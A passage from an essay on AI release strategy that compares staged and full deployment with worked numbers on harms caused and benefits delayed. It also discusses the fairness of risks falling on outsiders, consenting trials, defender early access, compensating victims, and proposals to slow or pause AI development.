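Suppose that full release would prevent *B* comparable harms a day, for example by helping people recognise fraud. Starting small loses 99% of those benefits for 70 days, so 69.3 × *B* harms occur that full release would have prevented. On totals alone, starting small is worth it if 69.3 × *B* is less than 990, which means *B* is below about 14 a day. That is a low limit for a product with 100 million daily uses, since it amounts to one prevented harm in every seven million uses. The limit is low because the large release causes harm for less than 11 days, whereas the small one delays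 most of the benefits for 70. If the company counts each harm it causes twice as heavily as one it fails to prevent, the limit doubles to about 29.

A company doesn't have to choose between 1% and everything, however. The table adds a first release at 10 million uses a day.

| Uses per day at first | Harms caused | Days until full release | Loss if *B* is 10 | Loss if *B* is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
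| 1 million | 70 | 70 | 763 | 1,456 |
| 10 million | 160 | 16 | 304 | 448 |
| 100 million | 1,060 | 0 | 1,060 | 1,060 |

The loss is the number of harms caused plus the number that go unprevented because of the delay. If *B* is 20, the smallest release does worse than full release. The middle release does much better than either, because it finds the problem in six days, compared with 60 for the smallest, and still limits the damage during the repair. Here it is the best of the three whenever *B* is between about 2 and 62. The harm from delay is therefore a good argument against starting too small, but a much weaker one for releasing to everyone at once.

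A company that objects to delay can also shorten it by looking harder for victims. If the company notices half of all harms instead of one in twenty, the smallest release takes 16 days instead of 70 and is better than full release as long as *B* is below about 62.

### Who gains and who loses

The totals treat everyone's losses as interchangeable. When *B* is 20, full release causes 990 more harms than the smallest release and prevents 1,386 more. Overall, 396 fewer people suffer harm, but the total does not show which people are harmed and which are spared.

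Suppose first that the same 10 million pensioners face both the scams the system makes possible and the scams it helps people recognise. Each has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of losing her savings with the smallest release, and about a 1 in 9,400 chance with full release. Full release makes every pensioner safer, so each has a good reason to accept it, even though nobody asked her and some will lose money they would otherwise have kept.

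Now suppose that the system protects only its users, while the scams reach only people who don't use it. The totals are the same, but 990 more outsiders lose their savings so that 1,386 more customers can keep theirs. The release improves no outsider's chances. If a company tells one of them that the benefits outweigh the harms, it means that other people's benefits outweigh her harm. That argument is much harder to make to her, though it might still justify a release if the benefits were far greater, such as lives saved at the cost of small sums of money.

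Risks to outsiders don't always fall on the worst off. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky technology and less time to wait for it, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable would. Giving priority to the worst off could therefore favour speed. But this would support a particular release only if its benefits reached those people. A diagnostic system for clinics without specialists might meet that condition, but a faster way to write marketing copy would not.

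### Between release and withholding

One way to preserve much of the benefit without exposing everybody is to run trials with people who agree to take part. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, though EconoTimes reports that the company has given no start date. Google is already trying out its medical system, AMIE, in real visits, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026). Such trials can supply evidence about benefits that simulations can't, and most of the risk falls on patients who can refuse it.

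Another option is to give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz argues that a company can responsibly move faster when it keeps control of a model it deploys, because it has better options if something goes wrong. Early access works well for software flaws, since the companies that maintain the software can repair them for everyone. It would work less well for fraud, because no company can fix people's vulnerability to scams in the same way, but banks and telephone companies could use a voice-cloning system to improve their defences before scammers got it. Defenders keep the head start only until somebody else releases a similar system.

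One way to test the claim that the benefits outweigh the harms is to ask whether users could pay to compensate the victims and still benefit. Suppose the 1,060 victims of the large release lose $5,000 each, or $5.3 million in total. The system handles about 1.06 billion uses before the company fixes the problem, so full compensation would cost half a cent per use. If the product is worth as much as the company says, users could pay that and still benefit. The victims would then get their money back, rather than being left with a loss because other people gained more. Someone would still have to find the victims, and money could not make up for a death.

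Governments could also build the ability to slow AI development without using it yet. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this "building the brakes" and says a wiser civilisation would probably use them quite a lot, even though this would delay AI's benefits. Preparing in this way would also reduce one of the dangers on Bostrom's list, that a pause comes too early and leaves people unwilling to pause later when it would help.

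In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a general pause but proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would apply to all the leading US developers, so a careful company would not fall behind a careless American rival by obeying it. The wait resembles the short pause that Bostrom favours because he expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers have the finished system to study. But Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, whereas Amodei's restricts how a company uses a model internally, so it would not by itself keep the model from the public.

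The wait would also give people outside the company little time to have a say. In an earlier essay, Amodei contrasted the slowness of legislation with the speed of AI, which in four years went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. No legislature could debate each new model in 90 days, though a standing regulator might be able to review one. A company could also use the time to run a small release and look for harm to outsiders. In the example above, finding and fixing the problem that way takes 70 days on average, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.
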